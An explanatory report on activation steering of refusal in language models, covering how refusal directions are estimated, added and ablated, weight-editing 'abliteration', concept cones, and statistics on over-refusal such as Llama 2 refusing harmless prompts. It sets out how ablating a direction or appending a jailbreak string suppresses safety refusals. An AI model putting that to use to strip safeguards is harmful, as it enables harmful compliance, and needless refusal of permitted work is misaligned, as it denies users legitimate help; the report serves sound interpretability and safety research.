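# Activation steering of refusal in language models, and the ethics of researching it

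## Refusal and the activations behind it

A language model refuses when it declines to do what a prompt asks. Companies train chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude to refuse some requests, chiefly those that could help someone do harm. Language models write text by repeatedly predicting the next piece, and since 2023 researchers have found traces of refusal in the numbers, called activations, that a model computes to make these predictions. They have also found that shifting these numbers while the model runs makes refusal more or less likely. Changing a model's behaviour this way is called activation steering. The same finding can help people strengthen or remove a safeguard, so publishing it raises ethical questions.

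### What counts as a refusal

Older chat models mostly refused in a set phrase. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), a taxonomy of refusals, lists 144 bare refusals from OpenAI's GPT-4o, and 72% of them use the same words to apologize and say the model can't assist. Newer models tend to give varying reasons, which makes it harder to define what counts as a refusal. Under the labelling instructions in *Refuse without Refusal* (2026), a response counts as a refusal if it looks helpful but withholds the core of what the user wanted. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) grades responses by how severely they refuse, in five steps from a direct answer to a shutdown in which the model refuses even safe related requests.

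Some blocks that users encounter come from a system outside the language model, so they are not refusals in this sense. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, runs separate classifiers alongside its Fable 5.1 model and expects them to block some benign requests as a precaution.

### How training produces it

A language model's initial training, on a vast body of text, does not teach it to refuse reliably. It learns to do so during fine-tuning, when further training on selected material adjusts its weights, the numbers that determine how it computes. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) cites OpenAI's observation that an early version of GPT-4 answered unsafe prompts helpfully, so later versions had to be trained to refuse them.

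*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI trains its models for safety. The first stage is supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate good answers. Developers produce these answers by giving a model the written safety policy along with a prompt, recording its reasoning and reply, and discarding unsafe replies. They then train on the rest with the policy removed from the prompt. The second stage is reinforcement learning, in which a scoring model rewards the model's answers and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. In the older version of this stage, the reward depended on whether the model had correctly refused, and models learned a boundary between requests to fulfil and requests to turn down.

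That boundary proved brittle because it depends on the intent that a prompt's wording suggests. OpenAI's o3 fully answered one technical request but refused another that asked for the same information in more suspicious words. The replacement, which OpenAI used for GPT-5, scores the output. Each response gets a safety score *s* and a helpfulness score *h*, both between 0 and 1, and the reward is *h* × *s*. An unsafe answer with *s* = 0 therefore gets no reward, however useful it is. A curt refusal with *s* = 1 and, for example, *h* = 0.2 gets a reward of 0.2, while a refusal that gives its reasons and offers a safe alternative might get 0.7. Models trained this way still refuse, but less often without explanation or an alternative, and *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes the same shift across the research literature. In the October 2025 edition of its Model Spec, a public document on how its models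 should behave, OpenAI (2025) has them follow instructions except in categories that "require refusal or safe completion". Much of the work on steering used models of the older kind, whose refusals were more uniform than those of current assistants, so its results may not carry over unchanged.

### The two errors

A model that refused everything would be harmless but useless, so developers need to limit both harmful compliance, where the model helps with something it should have declined, and over-refusal, where it refuses a harmless request. Röttger and colleagues report that Meta's Llama 2 responded to a question about where to buy a can of coke with a lecture on illegal substances. With its original system prompt (a developer's standing instructions, placed before the conversation), Llama 2 fully refused 38% of their 250 safe prompts and partly refused another 21.6%. Without the system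 prompt, it fully refused 14% and partly refused 15.6%. A small model from the French company Mistral refused almost no safe prompts but complied with even the most unsafe ones. When the testers added a protective system prompt, the Mistral model gave fewer unsafe answers, but its full refusals of safe prompts rose from 0.8% to 9.6%.

Within one model, reducing compliance with harmful requests tends to increase refusals of harmless ones, and vice versa. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) describes the same effect from stronger safety training. In its example, a programmer asks how to kill a Python process, and the word "kill" is enough to make the model refuse.

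The tradeoff is much looser between models. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) audited 21 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and alter, and found almost no correlation between refusing benign prompts and complying harmfully with toxic ones (r = −0.032). With so few models, the data can't rule out a moderate correlation in either direction. The individual results are more informative. On one set of test prompts, Llama-3-8B refused 11.12% of the benign ones and complied harmfully with 0.30% of the toxic ones, while DeepSeek-R1-7B had rates of 0.26% and 29.71%. Those two results are consistent with a tradeoff, but Qwen-2.5-7B did well on both measures (0.80% and 0.16%), and Airavata-7B, an Indian model, did badly on both (40.70% and 11.70%).

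Qwen and Airavata differ in how well they distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, which is separate from how readily they refuse. Newer models show both kinds of difference. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious coding requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also over-refused more often. In Anthropic's later results, Opus 5 combined high rates of harmless responses with some of the lowest over-refusal of any recent model. A reasonable worry about steering is that it may make a model more likely to refuse all requests without making it better at distinguishing the harmful ones.

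### From a prompt to the first word

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) gave Gemma 7B, an open-weight chat model from Google, the prompt "List three benefits that yoga has on physical health." Before the model receives such a prompt, software inserts it into a chat template, which has fixed markers showing where the user's turn begins and ends and where the assistant's begins. The software then splits the result into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, with the markers as separate tokens.

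Each token starts out as an embedding, a list of numbers that the model has learned for it. This list is the beginning of the token's residual stream, a running vector to which every layer of the model adds its output. A layer has two parts. Attention brings in information from the token itself and those before it, and a small network called an MLP then works on each token's vector separately. If **x** is a token's vector on entering a layer, the arithmetic is

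**x̃** = **x** + attention(**x** and the vectors before it)

**x**(next) = **x̃** + MLP(**x̃**)

Each layer only adds to the stream, so an early layer's contribution stays there unless a later layer cancels it. In this report, "activation" means the vector for one token at one layer. In GPT-2-XL, an early and small model, this vector has 1,600 numbers.

The model predicts the first word of its answer from the last token of the template, which comes after the entire request. After the final layer, it compares that token's vector with a stored vector for every token in its vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) writes this as Pr(*y* | *x*) ∝ exp(λ(*x*) · γ(*y*)), where λ(*x*) is the vector for the context, γ(*y*) is the vector for a candidate token, and the dot is a dot product. Arditi and colleagues always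 took the most likely token, which was "Sure" for the yoga prompt. The model added it to the text and repeated the process for each next token until it had produced a list of benefits.

Then they shifted the activations towards refusal. With the same prompt and weights, the model began its answer with "I am unable to provide information" and warned that yoga could be dangerous.

A model that refuses may have been close to answering. *Please refuse to answer me!* (2026) reports that when models over-refuse, tokens that would have begun a real answer are still among the candidates for the first word, but the model fails to select them.

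### Directions, in two dimensions

If a model's activations held only two numbers, each activation could be drawn as an arrow on a sheet of paper. For example, the activation **x** = (5, 0) has length 5, and the direction **d** = (0.6, 0.8) has length 1. We get their dot product by multiplying matching entries and adding the results, which gives 5 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8 = 3. Because **d** has length 1, the result is how far **x** extends along **d**.

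The projection of **x** onto **d** is the part of **x** that lies along **d**, which is 3 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.8, 2.4). Subtracting it from **x** leaves (3.2, −2.4), whose dot product with **d** is zero. Cosine similarity divides the dot product of **x** and **d** by both their lengths, 3 / (5 × 1) = 0.6, so it compares their directions regardless of length. It ranges from 1 for the same direction, through 0 for a right angle, to −1 for opposite directions.

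Adding twice **d** to **x** gives (6.2, 1.6) and raises the dot product with **d** from 3 to 5. Steering by activation addition means adding a multiple of a direction to the activations, which is the same sum in thousands of dimensions. The model also scores possible next tokens by dot products, so a shift in the final vector raises the scores of tokens whose vectors point the same way. A shift made earlier passes through the remaining layers first, so its effect is harder to predict.

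Unlike arrows drawn on paper, two randomly chosen directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly always close to perpendicular. A cosine similarity near zero is therefore weak evidence that two concepts are unrelated in any interesting way. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) relay this objection to some well-known results in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*.

### Concepts as directions

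This arithmetic is useful only if directions in a model's activation space have meaning. According to the linear representation hypothesis, they do, because the model represents concepts as directions. The idea goes back to word vectors of 2013, in which "king" minus "queen" was close to "man" minus "woman". Such analogies were less reliable than this famous example suggests. Lee and colleagues recount that one popular set of word vectors reached 75% accuracy on them but fell below 30% on a larger test.

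*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) calls the linear representation hypothesis "not one hypothesis but a family". The strong form, that all features are directions, looks false because researchers have found language models that represent the days of the week in a circle. There is plentiful evidence for the weak form, that some features are directions. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey, describes work on directions for truth, place and time. But the weak form is very hard to refute, and Lee and colleagues argue that such a claim has a definite meaning only when it specifies the model, the location within it, the definition of the feature and the test data.

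For example, a model trained on the board game Othello represents stones linearly as "mine" or "yours" rather than as black or white. Linear probes, which are simple classifiers that read a concept off the activations, reached 99% accuracy at telling "my" stones from "yours", but only 62–75% at telling black stones from white.

Refusal requires only the weak form, which needs to be checked in each model. A probe may pick out activations that accompany refusal without helping to cause it. Steering experiments matter because they change the activations and test whether refusal changes as a result. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) proves that the number of features can grow exponentially with the number of neurons. To fit this many, according to *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction* (2025), features sit in almost perpendicular directions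 and interfere a little with one another, so steering along one may disturb others.

### The steering papers of 2023

By 2016, researchers had used a similar technique in image models, adding a "smile" direction to faces. In 2022, others searched for steering vectors in language models by optimisation, running a new search for each vector. Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, computed vectors without optimisation. They ran a model on two contrasting prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", subtracted one set of activations from the other, and added a multiple of the difference to the model's activations as it processed a different prompt. At the best setting, a wedding vector raised the share of GPT-2-XL's continuations that mentioned weddings from about 2% to over 90%.

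*Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, October 2023) extended this work by using the same kind of vector to monitor a model as well as control it. The paper applied this approach to concepts including honesty, power-seeking and harmlessness. Its honesty methods raised accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions, by 18.1 percentage points over the unassisted model.

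Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, extended the method to refusal in a model with safety training. They thought a single pair of prompts was too noisy, so they averaged the difference in activations over hundreds of pairs. Each pair was a multiple-choice question that ended once in the answer showing a behaviour and once in the opposite answer. Refusal was one of seven behaviours they studied. On 50 held-out questions, Llama 2 13B Chat gave the refusing answer an average probability of 0.78. Adding the vector raised this to 0.86, and subtracting it lowered it to 0.56. The effects are real but modest, and choosing a letter is quite different from refusing in free text. The team also had GPT-4 rate open-ended answers, and in these steering moved all seven behaviours in the intended direction.

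*Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) later identified a weakness in the method, which adds the same amount regardless of how much of the behaviour is already present. In the two-dimensional example, adding 2 raises one activation's score from 3 to 5 and another's from −1 to only 1, so the same addition can leave two prompts with very different scores.

### Steering, prompting and fine-tuning

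A prompt changes the text a model reads, and fine-tuning changes its weights. Steering changes the model's activations without altering the prompt or the weights, and only for as long as someone keeps applying it. However, Arditi and colleagues showed that one form of steering is exactly equivalent to a permanent edit to the weights, known in the community as abliteration.

Steering is not always more effective than prompting. In the Llama 2 experiments, a system prompt asking for refusal raised the probability of the refusing answer to 0.95, well above the probability with the vector alone. Adding the vector to the prompt lowered it slightly, to 0.92. Panickssery and colleagues saw something similar after fine-tuning Llama 2 7B Chat to refuse: steering towards refusal then reduced the refusal score, which they call counter-intuitive. These results suggest that the effects of steering do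 not simply add to those of prompting or fine-tuning.

Prompting, fine-tuning and steering also differ in who can use them. Anyone with access to a chat assistant can write a prompt, and some companies let customers fine-tune a hosted model, which runs on the provider's own machines. Steering requires access to the activations during the computation. The provider of a hosted model has that access, but its users ordinarily do not, because they only send and receive text. Anyone who has downloaded an open-weight model and has the hardware to run it can read and alter every activation, for protective or harmful purposes. All 13 chat models that Arditi and colleagues studied were open-weight.

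## How a refusal direction is estimated and tested

Most researchers estimate a refusal direction by comparing two sets of prompts, typically harmful ones that a model refuses and harmless ones that it answers. They record the model's activation for each prompt at the same layer and the same point in the chat template, average the activations within each set, and subtract one average from the other. The result is the difference-in-means. For a harmful set *H* and a harmless set *S*, it is

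**r** = (1/|*H*|) Σ **x**(*p*) − (1/|*S*|) Σ **x**(*q*)

Here |*H*| and |*S*| are the numbers of prompts in the two sets, **x**(*p*) is the activation for prompt *p*, and the first sum is over *H* and the second over *S*.

Any one harmful prompt differs from any one harmless prompt in many ways, such as subject, length and phrasing. Averaging cancels these differences if they vary at random between the sets, and subtracting removes whatever the sets have in common. The subtraction is important. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) includes a control that averages refusal activations without subtracting anything, and the only vocabulary tokens this average favoured were generic sentence openers such as "As", "The" and "There".

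Suppose again that each activation holds only two numbers, and that the average is (4, 3) on harmful prompts and (1, −1) on harmless ones. The difference-in-means is (3, 4), which has length 5. Dividing by the length gives the unit direction **d** = (0.6, 0.8). The dot product with **d** is 4.8 for the harmful average and −0.2 for the harmless one. The averages are therefore 5 apart along **d** and do not differ at right angles to it.

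### Adding the direction and taking it away

Two kinds of steering test whether the difference between the averages affects refusal.

Activation addition replaces **x** with **x** + α**r**, where the number α sets the strength. With α = 1, the activation (2, 1) becomes (5, 5), and its dot product with **d** rises from 2 to 7. The same addition moves the harmless average (1, −1) to the harmful average (4, 3), so on average it gives a harmless prompt the activation of a harmful one without changing the prompt's text.

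Directional ablation replaces **x** with **x** − (**x** · **d**)**d**. For the activation (2, 1), the dot product with **d** is 2, so the part along **d** is (1.2, 1.6). Removing it leaves (0.8, −0.6). Ablating the two averages turns both into (1.12, −0.84), so the model can no longer use this direction to distinguish the average harmful prompt from the average harmless one, although individual prompts still differ in other ways.

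In April 2024, Arditi and his co-authors explained the reasoning behind these tests in *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*, a preview of their paper. They had first tried to trace refusal through individual components of the model, but found only the rough outlines of a circuit and little insight. They then proposed that many different harmful prompts produce one intermediate feature, which triggers refusal. If so, adding the feature should make a model refuse harmless requests, and erasing it should stop the model from refusing harmful ones.

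A refusal direction is tested for sufficiency by adding it to the model's activations, which should make the model refuse harmless requests, and for necessity by removing it, which should stop the model from refusing harmful ones. Neither result is convincing alone. A large enough push in an arbitrary direction might disrupt the model so badly that it stops answering, and removing part of its activations might weaken refusal by damaging the model. The model might also have two independent mechanisms for refusal, in which case pushing along either direction would cause refusal, but removing one would leave the other working. These explanations become much less likely when the same direction passes both tests and the model otherwise works normally.

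Passing both tests shows only that the direction is sufficient and necessary for refusal in a particular model, on particular prompts and at a particular strength. Later layers could restore a removed component, so the necessity test is informative only if the component stays out for the whole computation.

### The 2024 experiment

Arditi and colleagues ran both tests on every chat model they studied. The models came from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma and Llama families and ranged from 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they computed differences-in-means from 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts, all from published sets. Because a model has many layers, this produced many candidate directions. They chose one using 32 more prompts of each kind, then tested it on prompts they had not used to compute or choose the direction.

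A refusal direction should be tested on different prompts from those used to choose it, because the best of many candidates usually scores well partly by luck. Testing it on the same prompts would make it look more effective than it is.

The selection rule also affects how much the results prove. For the preview, the team chose the direction only by how well ablating it suppressed refusal, so it could have failed to induce refusal. According to *COSMIC* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2025), the full paper's rule also required a candidate to induce some refusal and to leave the model's first output token on harmless prompts largely unaffected. The full paper's induction result is therefore slightly less independent of the selection rule, though the team still measured it on new prompts.

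Adding the direction made the models refuse harmless requests, as in the yoga example. In the preview's other examples, steered Gemma 7B declined to list five books about machine learning, saying a list would be "unethical and potentially harmful", and answered a question about why gamification is important in education by warning that gamification can be addictive. The preview calls the induced refusals unsurprising, since Zou and colleagues had already increased refusal by adding a harmfulness direction. In that experiment, refusal of harmless prompts rose by eight percentage points in Vicuna 13B, an open-weight chat model.

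Ablation, which removes the direction, was the newer result. On 100 harmful requests, the ablated models refused far less often, and a separate safety classifier rated more of their answers as unsafe. The classifier is important because a model could stop using the usual refusal phrases without giving harmful help. Abliteration makes this change permanent.

General damage to the models is unlikely to explain the drop in refusals. The researchers compared models with and without the direction on MMLU (general knowledge), ARC (science questions) and GSM8K (school mathematics problems). For the largest model of each generation, scores rose or fell by at most 1.5 percentage points. However, accuracy on TruthfulQA fell for every one of these models, by between 1.0 and 3.5 points.

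Arditi and colleagues point out that TruthfulQA includes questions about misinformation, stereotypes and conspiracies, which are close to subjects that models refuse. The direction may therefore affect how a model handles doubtful claims as well as whether it declines a request. The drop on TruthfulQA is small but consistent, which suggests that ablation removes more than refusal.

The team also looked for signs that the direction matters without steering. They used a string of text that, when added after a harmful request, makes Qwen 1.8B answer it. With the string added, the activations pointed much less in the refusal direction and resembled those for harmless prompts. A random string of the same length did not have this effect. The model's behaviour and activations changed together, which is useful evidence, although it comes from one string and one small model.

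### What the direction might mean

The "refusal direction" is named for what happens when researchers push a model's activations along it. Arditi and colleagues say it may represent another concept, such as harm or danger, or nothing that people could easily put into words. They also say that their method for finding it relies on rules of thumb and is probably not the best available. They present the study as proof that such directions exist in the models they tested, and warn that the finding may not hold for larger, proprietary or future models.

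Some of their own results support the "harm" reading. The steered refusals include reasons about danger and ethics. The team also examined base models, which have not yet been fine-tuned into chat assistants. In these models, harmful and harmless prompts already separated along the refusal direction taken from the corresponding chat model. Base models don't reliably refuse, so the direction is unlikely to have begun as a decision to refuse. Fine-tuning may have linked an existing representation of harm to refusal.

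However, a model can represent a request as harmful without refusing it. Zou and colleagues found that their harmfulness directions still classified prompts accurately after they had appended text that made the model refuse less. A literature review in *Genesis Steering* (2026) cites later evidence that models can represent harmfulness and refusal separately. A difference-in-means between harmful and harmless prompts may well mix the two, because they nearly always occur together in its training data.

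The preview also reports a principal component analysis, which finds the axis along which a set of points varies most without using group labels. Activations from harmful and harmless prompts separated along this first axis alone, and beyond a certain depth in the model the axis matched the difference-in-means direction. So the direction is more than an artefact of labelling the prompts in advance. But when two very different sets of prompts are combined, the largest variation will often be the difference between the sets, whatever that difference is, so the analysis can't show whether the axis represents refusal, harm or subject matter.

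The necessity result is also limited in reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer. *Beyond a Single Direction* (2026) tested such models on 100 harmful requests that they had refused. Steering the activations worked less well when the original chain of thought was kept than when the model could rewrite it. A chain of thought written under steering also affected the answer after the steering stopped. These models seem to refuse through both their activations and their written reasoning, so removing a direction from the activations does not test everything that refusal depends on.

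### How the choice of contrast changes the result

Difference-in-means captures whatever differs systematically between the two sets of prompts, including differences the researcher didn't intend. Arditi and colleagues drew their harmful and harmless prompts from separate collections, and prompts written to test safety tend to differ from everyday instructions in subject and vocabulary as well as intent. The resulting direction could reflect harmfulness, topics such as crime and weapons, or writing style rather than refusal. Pairing each harmful prompt with a harmless one on the same subject reduces the problem, but the prompts in each pair still differ in harmfulness.

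A second approach sorts prompts by how the model responded. *Question, Then Affirm* (2026) presented 64 scenes to a model, each once as a statement and once as a question, labelled every input by whether the model refused it, and took the difference between the two groups' averages. This gets closer to the model's decision, because a harmful prompt that the model answered goes into the "answered" group. The advantage disappears if the model refuses every harmful prompt and no others, since sorting by harmfulness and sorting by response then produce the same groups.

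Sorting by behaviour can also find a different kind of refusal. In *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient*, Suresh, Dayal and colleagues (2026) studied three models that take images as well as text. They asked harmless questions that the accompanying image could not answer, and derived a direction from the difference between questions the models refused and questions they attempted. Adding this direction increased refusal, mostly for reasons other than safety. Of the responses that changed from an answer to a refusal, between 42.6% and 81.6% cited insufficient evidence in the image. Changes to a refusal on safety grounds never exceeded 1.1% of the items tested. This direction and the one from 2024 could both fairly be called refusal directions, but they make models refuse for different reasons.

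A third approach keeps the request the same and varies the response. The steering baselines in *C-ΔΘ* (2026) use 100 harmless requests, each followed by 100 stock phrases of refusal and 100 of compliance, which gives 10,000 examples on each side. Both sides contain the same requests, so any difference between them must come from the responses, including their wording. A direction estimated from these examples may therefore represent the wording of a refusal, such as an opening apology, more than the judgement that leads to one.

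Longer and more varied responses might make the estimated direction less dependent on stock phrases. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026) pairs requests with refusing and affirming responses generated by a model. Even five directions estimated from the contrast between these responses did not capture everything refusal means outside safety.

The choice of what to subtract matters just as much when researchers compare a model before and after safety training. *Measuring Alignment-Induced Activation Shifts Correctly* (2026) looks for the main direction in which training moves a model's activations. At first, this direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.18 to 0.39 with the difference-in-means direction of Arditi and his co-authors. Training had shifted the activations for all prompts in a similar way, which hid the other changes. Using the same chat template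 throughout did not solve the problem. Once the researchers subtracted the shared shift, the similarity rose to 0.77 in a Llama model, 0.86 in a Gemma model and 0.50 in a Qwen model. The lower figure for Qwen suggests that a single direction fits some model families better than others.

*Genesis Steering* reviews further ways in which a contrast can mislead. The reliability of a direction depends on the design of the prompts and on which activations researchers read, and a direction can mix refusal with style or general ability. The paper proposes estimating directions from the examples used to fine-tune the model, which avoids the need for a separate reference set. This may suit a developer who has those examples, but outside researchers often don't have them.

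### Controls for a direction

If adding a direction makes a model refuse more, other directions might have done the same. Researchers can partly test this by adding a random direction of the same length. If the random direction has no effect, length alone can't explain the result. But this control is fairly easy to pass, because a random direction is nearly perpendicular to almost everything the model represents and so may miss all the features that matter.

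In a harder test, researchers randomly shuffle the labels "refused" and "answered" across the same activations and compute the difference-in-means again. The new direction differs from the original only in that its labels are unrelated to the model's behaviour. If it steers as well as the original, the original's effect does not come from the difference between refusing and answering.

Suresh and colleagues used both controls. They matched the refused and answered questions by category, so that the direction would not simply separate types of question, and they shuffled labels only within categories. On 900 test questions without added instructions, the real direction raised refusal in their smallest model by 8.0 percentage points, while the random direction lowered it by 0.1 points and the shuffled one by 1.6. Across the three models and two versions of the prompt, refusal was 4.9 to 11.9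 points higher with the real direction than with the controls. The team used only one random and one shuffled direction per model, so the experiment does not show how much the effects of such controls vary.

Another check is whether the direction makes the model refuse everything. The same team gave each model 704 simple requests to describe an image, and steering produced no refusals. These requests are very different from unanswerable questions about an image, so the result rules out blanket refusal but not errors on requests that more closely resemble such questions. The team also tested the direction on new images, and under instructions that were not used to estimate it. Refusal rose in all 21 combinations of model and instruction, by 1.1 to 15.1 points, and the increase was statistically clear in 20 of them.

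A held-out test is weak evidence if researchers keep adjusting the direction after seeing the results. *Question, Then Affirm* fixed the direction before its main analysis, and the 13 cases it examined did not overlap with the 64 scenes used to estimate the direction. With so few cases, the conclusion depends heavily on how they were chosen.

Even a direction that passes all these tests may not be the one a model normally uses. Suresh and colleagues say that their intervention can influence what the model writes, but does not establish that the unaltered model uses this direction to work out whether a question is answerable. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) makes an even weaker claim, using both addition and ablation to test whether directions are relevant to refusal, "rather than to establish causal mediation". This caution seems right for addition, but ablation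 gives stronger evidence of normal use because it removes something the unaltered model produced itself.

### Other ways to find a direction

The 2024 selection method depends on recognising refusals from the model's first words. This can fail with newer models, whose refusals begin in varied ways. For example, a test for "I" as the first word would count "I can do that!" as a refusal and miss a response beginning "Here's why I cannot help".

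COSMIC, which Siu and colleagues propose, starts with the same differences-in-means and changes only the selection step, which does not use the model's output. For each candidate direction, it compares the activations for harmless prompts after the direction is added with the normal activations for harmful prompts. It also compares the activations for harmful prompts after the direction is ablated with the normal activations for harmless prompts. It then selects the candidate with the highest total cosine similarity across the two comparisons.

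The team reports that COSMIC steers about as well as earlier methods. It also works on models that refuse everything, whose outputs don't distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones. With weakly trained models, it could increase safe behaviour while adding few false refusals. But COSMIC scores a direction higher when it makes the model's activations on harmless prompts resemble those on harmful ones, so it can't show whether the direction represents harm or refusal.

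Researchers also disagree about what value the component along **d** should have after ablation. Directional ablation sets it to zero, but zero is not necessarily the normal value for a harmless prompt. In the two-number example, harmless prompts average −0.2. A variant called affine concept editing, which Siu and colleagues also tested, sets the component to the harmless average instead. It turns (2, 1) into (0.68, −0.76) rather than (0.8, −0.6). The difference between the two results is small here, but it grows as the harmless average gets further from zero.

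In iterative nullspace projection, researchers train a linear classifier to tell harmful activations from harmless ones, remove the direction it used, and train another classifier on what is left. They repeat this until a new classifier can no longer tell the two apart. This produces a series of directions; *Extracting Persona Subspaces Through Iterative Nullspace Projection For Modulation* (2026) reports 22 for refusal.

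*Refusal Beyond a Single Direction* (Rocchetti and Ferrara, 2026) compares this method with difference-in-means on five open-weight chat models. It uses the series of directions in two ways. Nullspace projection removes the activation's components along them, much as ablation does for one direction. Counterfactual flipping pushes the activation to the other side. In the two-number example, flipping (2, 1) along **d** changes its component from 2 to −2, and the activation becomes (−0.4, −2.2).

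Flipping was about as effective at suppressing refusal as ablating the difference-in-means direction, and projection was consistently less effective. Projection left the activations between the harmful and harmless clusters, while flipping moved them into the opposite cluster. Rocchetti and Ferrara suggest that a model may represent the absence of a concept differently from its opposite. If they are right, removing the refusal component from an activation does not make it equivalent to the activation for a request the model represents as harmless. They call the comparison preliminary.

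Researchers can also start without a contrast by training a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that learns to rebuild each activation as a sum of a few vectors from a large dictionary. They then look for dictionary entries, called features, that are active when the model refuses. This can break a direction into parts that may be easier to interpret. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* uses this method to identify features shared by refusals in different categories. *EmoRSS* (2026), a method for reducing over-refusal of emotional prompts, combines the two approaches by finding the 32 features most closely aligned with an existing direction and keeping only the part of the direction that those features can account for.

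Two steering directions can pass the same behavioural test but produce different internal states. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, a direction from a linear probe and a single sparse autoencoder feature had indistinguishable effects on behaviour. Steering with the probe direction moved the activations for wrong answers towards the pattern found in ordinary refusals, while steering with the feature produced patterns dominated by the opening words of a refusal.

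Researchers can also learn a vector by optimisation. Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026), in *What Drives Representation Steering?*, compared a difference-in-means vector with two learned vectors in a Gemma model and a Llama model. One learned vector was trained on text that showed the desired behaviour, and the other on pairs of preferred and rejected responses. The vectors had cosine similarities of 0.10 to 0.42, which are modest but well above the near-zero similarity of random directions.

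The team then traced which connections between the model's components carried the effect of each vector. Roughly a tenth of the connections were enough to recover 85% of the effect, while random sets twice as large recovered less than 10%. The sets for different vectors overlapped by about 90% or more, and a set found with one vector also worked for the others. So quite different vectors can produce refusal through mostly the same connections, and a low cosine similarity between two estimates does not prove that one of them is wrong.

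The same experiments give some idea of how the vectors work. Attention determines which earlier tokens a model draws on and what information it takes from them. When Cheng and colleagues kept the first of these fixed at its unsteered values, steering lost only 8.83% of its performance across three model families. Refusal steering therefore seems to change mainly what information the model carries forward, and much less which tokens it draws on.

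Researchers have set 85–96% of a refusal vector's entries to zero and kept most of its effect. *Refusal Steering* (2025), by contrast, weights prompts by how strongly the model refused them and obtains a vector whose entries shrink gradually from largest to smallest. The paper concludes that refusal is spread over many dimensions and not concentrated in a single direction. This doesn't follow, because a single direction can have thousands of non-zero entries, just as (0.6, 0.8) is one direction with two. To find out whether refusal needs more than one direction, researchers have to test several directions against each other.

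## Whether refusal is one direction or several

The experiments in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi et al., 2024) support the claim that each model tested has at least one direction that induces refusal when researchers add it and suppresses refusal when they remove it. Other directions might do the same, although the title is easy to read as a claim that each model has only one. A direction with these effects also need not represent a single concept.

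Since 2025, several papers have reported that refusal involves more than one direction. A few of their results count against the narrow claim, but most count only against the broad reading of the title.

### How several directions can give the same control

Suppose again that an activation holds two numbers, plotted as a point, and that the model refuses whenever the point lies to the right of a vertical line at 3. The average harmless prompt is at (1, 0) and the average harmful prompt is at (4, 0). Only the horizontal position matters, so this model has a single rule for refusing.

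The directions **a** = (0.8, 0.6) and **b** = (0.6, −0.8) are at right angles, so their cosine similarity is zero. Adding four times **a** moves the harmless prompt to (4.2, 2.4), and adding four times **b** moves it to (3.4, −3.2). Both points are to the right of the line, so the model refuses. Ablating **a** from the harmful prompt leaves (1.44, −1.92), and ablating **b** leaves (2.56, 1.92). Both points are to the left of the line, so the model no longer refuses. Each direction passes the tests for sufficiency and necessity, although the two are at right angles and the model has only one rule.

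A third direction, **c** = (0.28, 0.96), points almost straight up. Adding eight times **c** moves the harmless prompt to (3.24, 7.68), which the model refuses. But ablating **c** leaves the harmful prompt at about (3.69, −1.08), which the model still refuses. Adding enough of **c** therefore causes refusal even though refusal hardly depends on it. This makes addition an easier test to pass than ablation, so a study that only adds directions will tend to find more refusal directions than one that also ablates them.

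### Concept cones

Every direction between **a** and **b** passes both tests too, so together they fill a wedge. With three perpendicular edges, the same shape looks like the corner of a room. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for such regions, which they call concept cones, in models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. A cone with *N* dimensions contains every direction

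**r** = λ₁**e**₁ + λ₂**e**₂ + … + λ*ₙ***e***ₙ*, with *n* = *N*, no λ below zero and at least one above it,

where the edges **e** are perpendicular and have length 1. The λs can't be negative because the reverse of a refusal direction weakens refusal.

The team found each cone's edges by optimisation instead of averaging activations. They looked for directions where adding more of the direction made refusal steadily more likely, and removing it stopped refusal of harmful prompts but left the answers to harmless ones unchanged. They then also tested 256 random directions from each cone.

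All the models had cones of up to five dimensions. As dimensions were added, more of the sampled directions had little effect, and this happened faster in small models. The team suggests that larger models have more room for refusal directions because their activations hold more numbers (5,120 in the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model and 1,536 in the 1.5-billion one). Because the effect declines gradually, five is a rough figure, not a count of separate parts.

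The optimised directions also had milder side effects. As in the 2024 experiment, ablating the difference-in-means direction lowered scores on TruthfulQA. Gemma 2 9B's score fell from 61.1 to 52.8, but only to 56.7 with an optimised direction. Across seven models, the drop was on average about 40% smaller with optimised directions. Some of what is removed by ablating the difference-in-means direction is therefore not needed for refusal, which is a good reason to doubt that this direction represents one concept.

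A single rule can produce a two-dimensional cone, as in the drawing, so finding a cone does not prove that a model has several mechanisms for refusing. Wollschläger and colleagues recognised this problem and tested for it. They found a refusal direction perpendicular to the difference-in-means direction, ablated one of the two, and measured how strongly the activations still pointed along the other. Whichever direction they ablated, the other weakened in later layers. Two directions can be perpendicular at one layer and still affect each other, because later layers mix them.

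The team therefore proposed a stricter standard, representational independence. Two directions **u** and **v** meet it if, at every layer under study,

cos(**x**, **u**) is the same with and without ablation of **v**, and cos(**x**, **v**) is the same with and without ablation of **u**.

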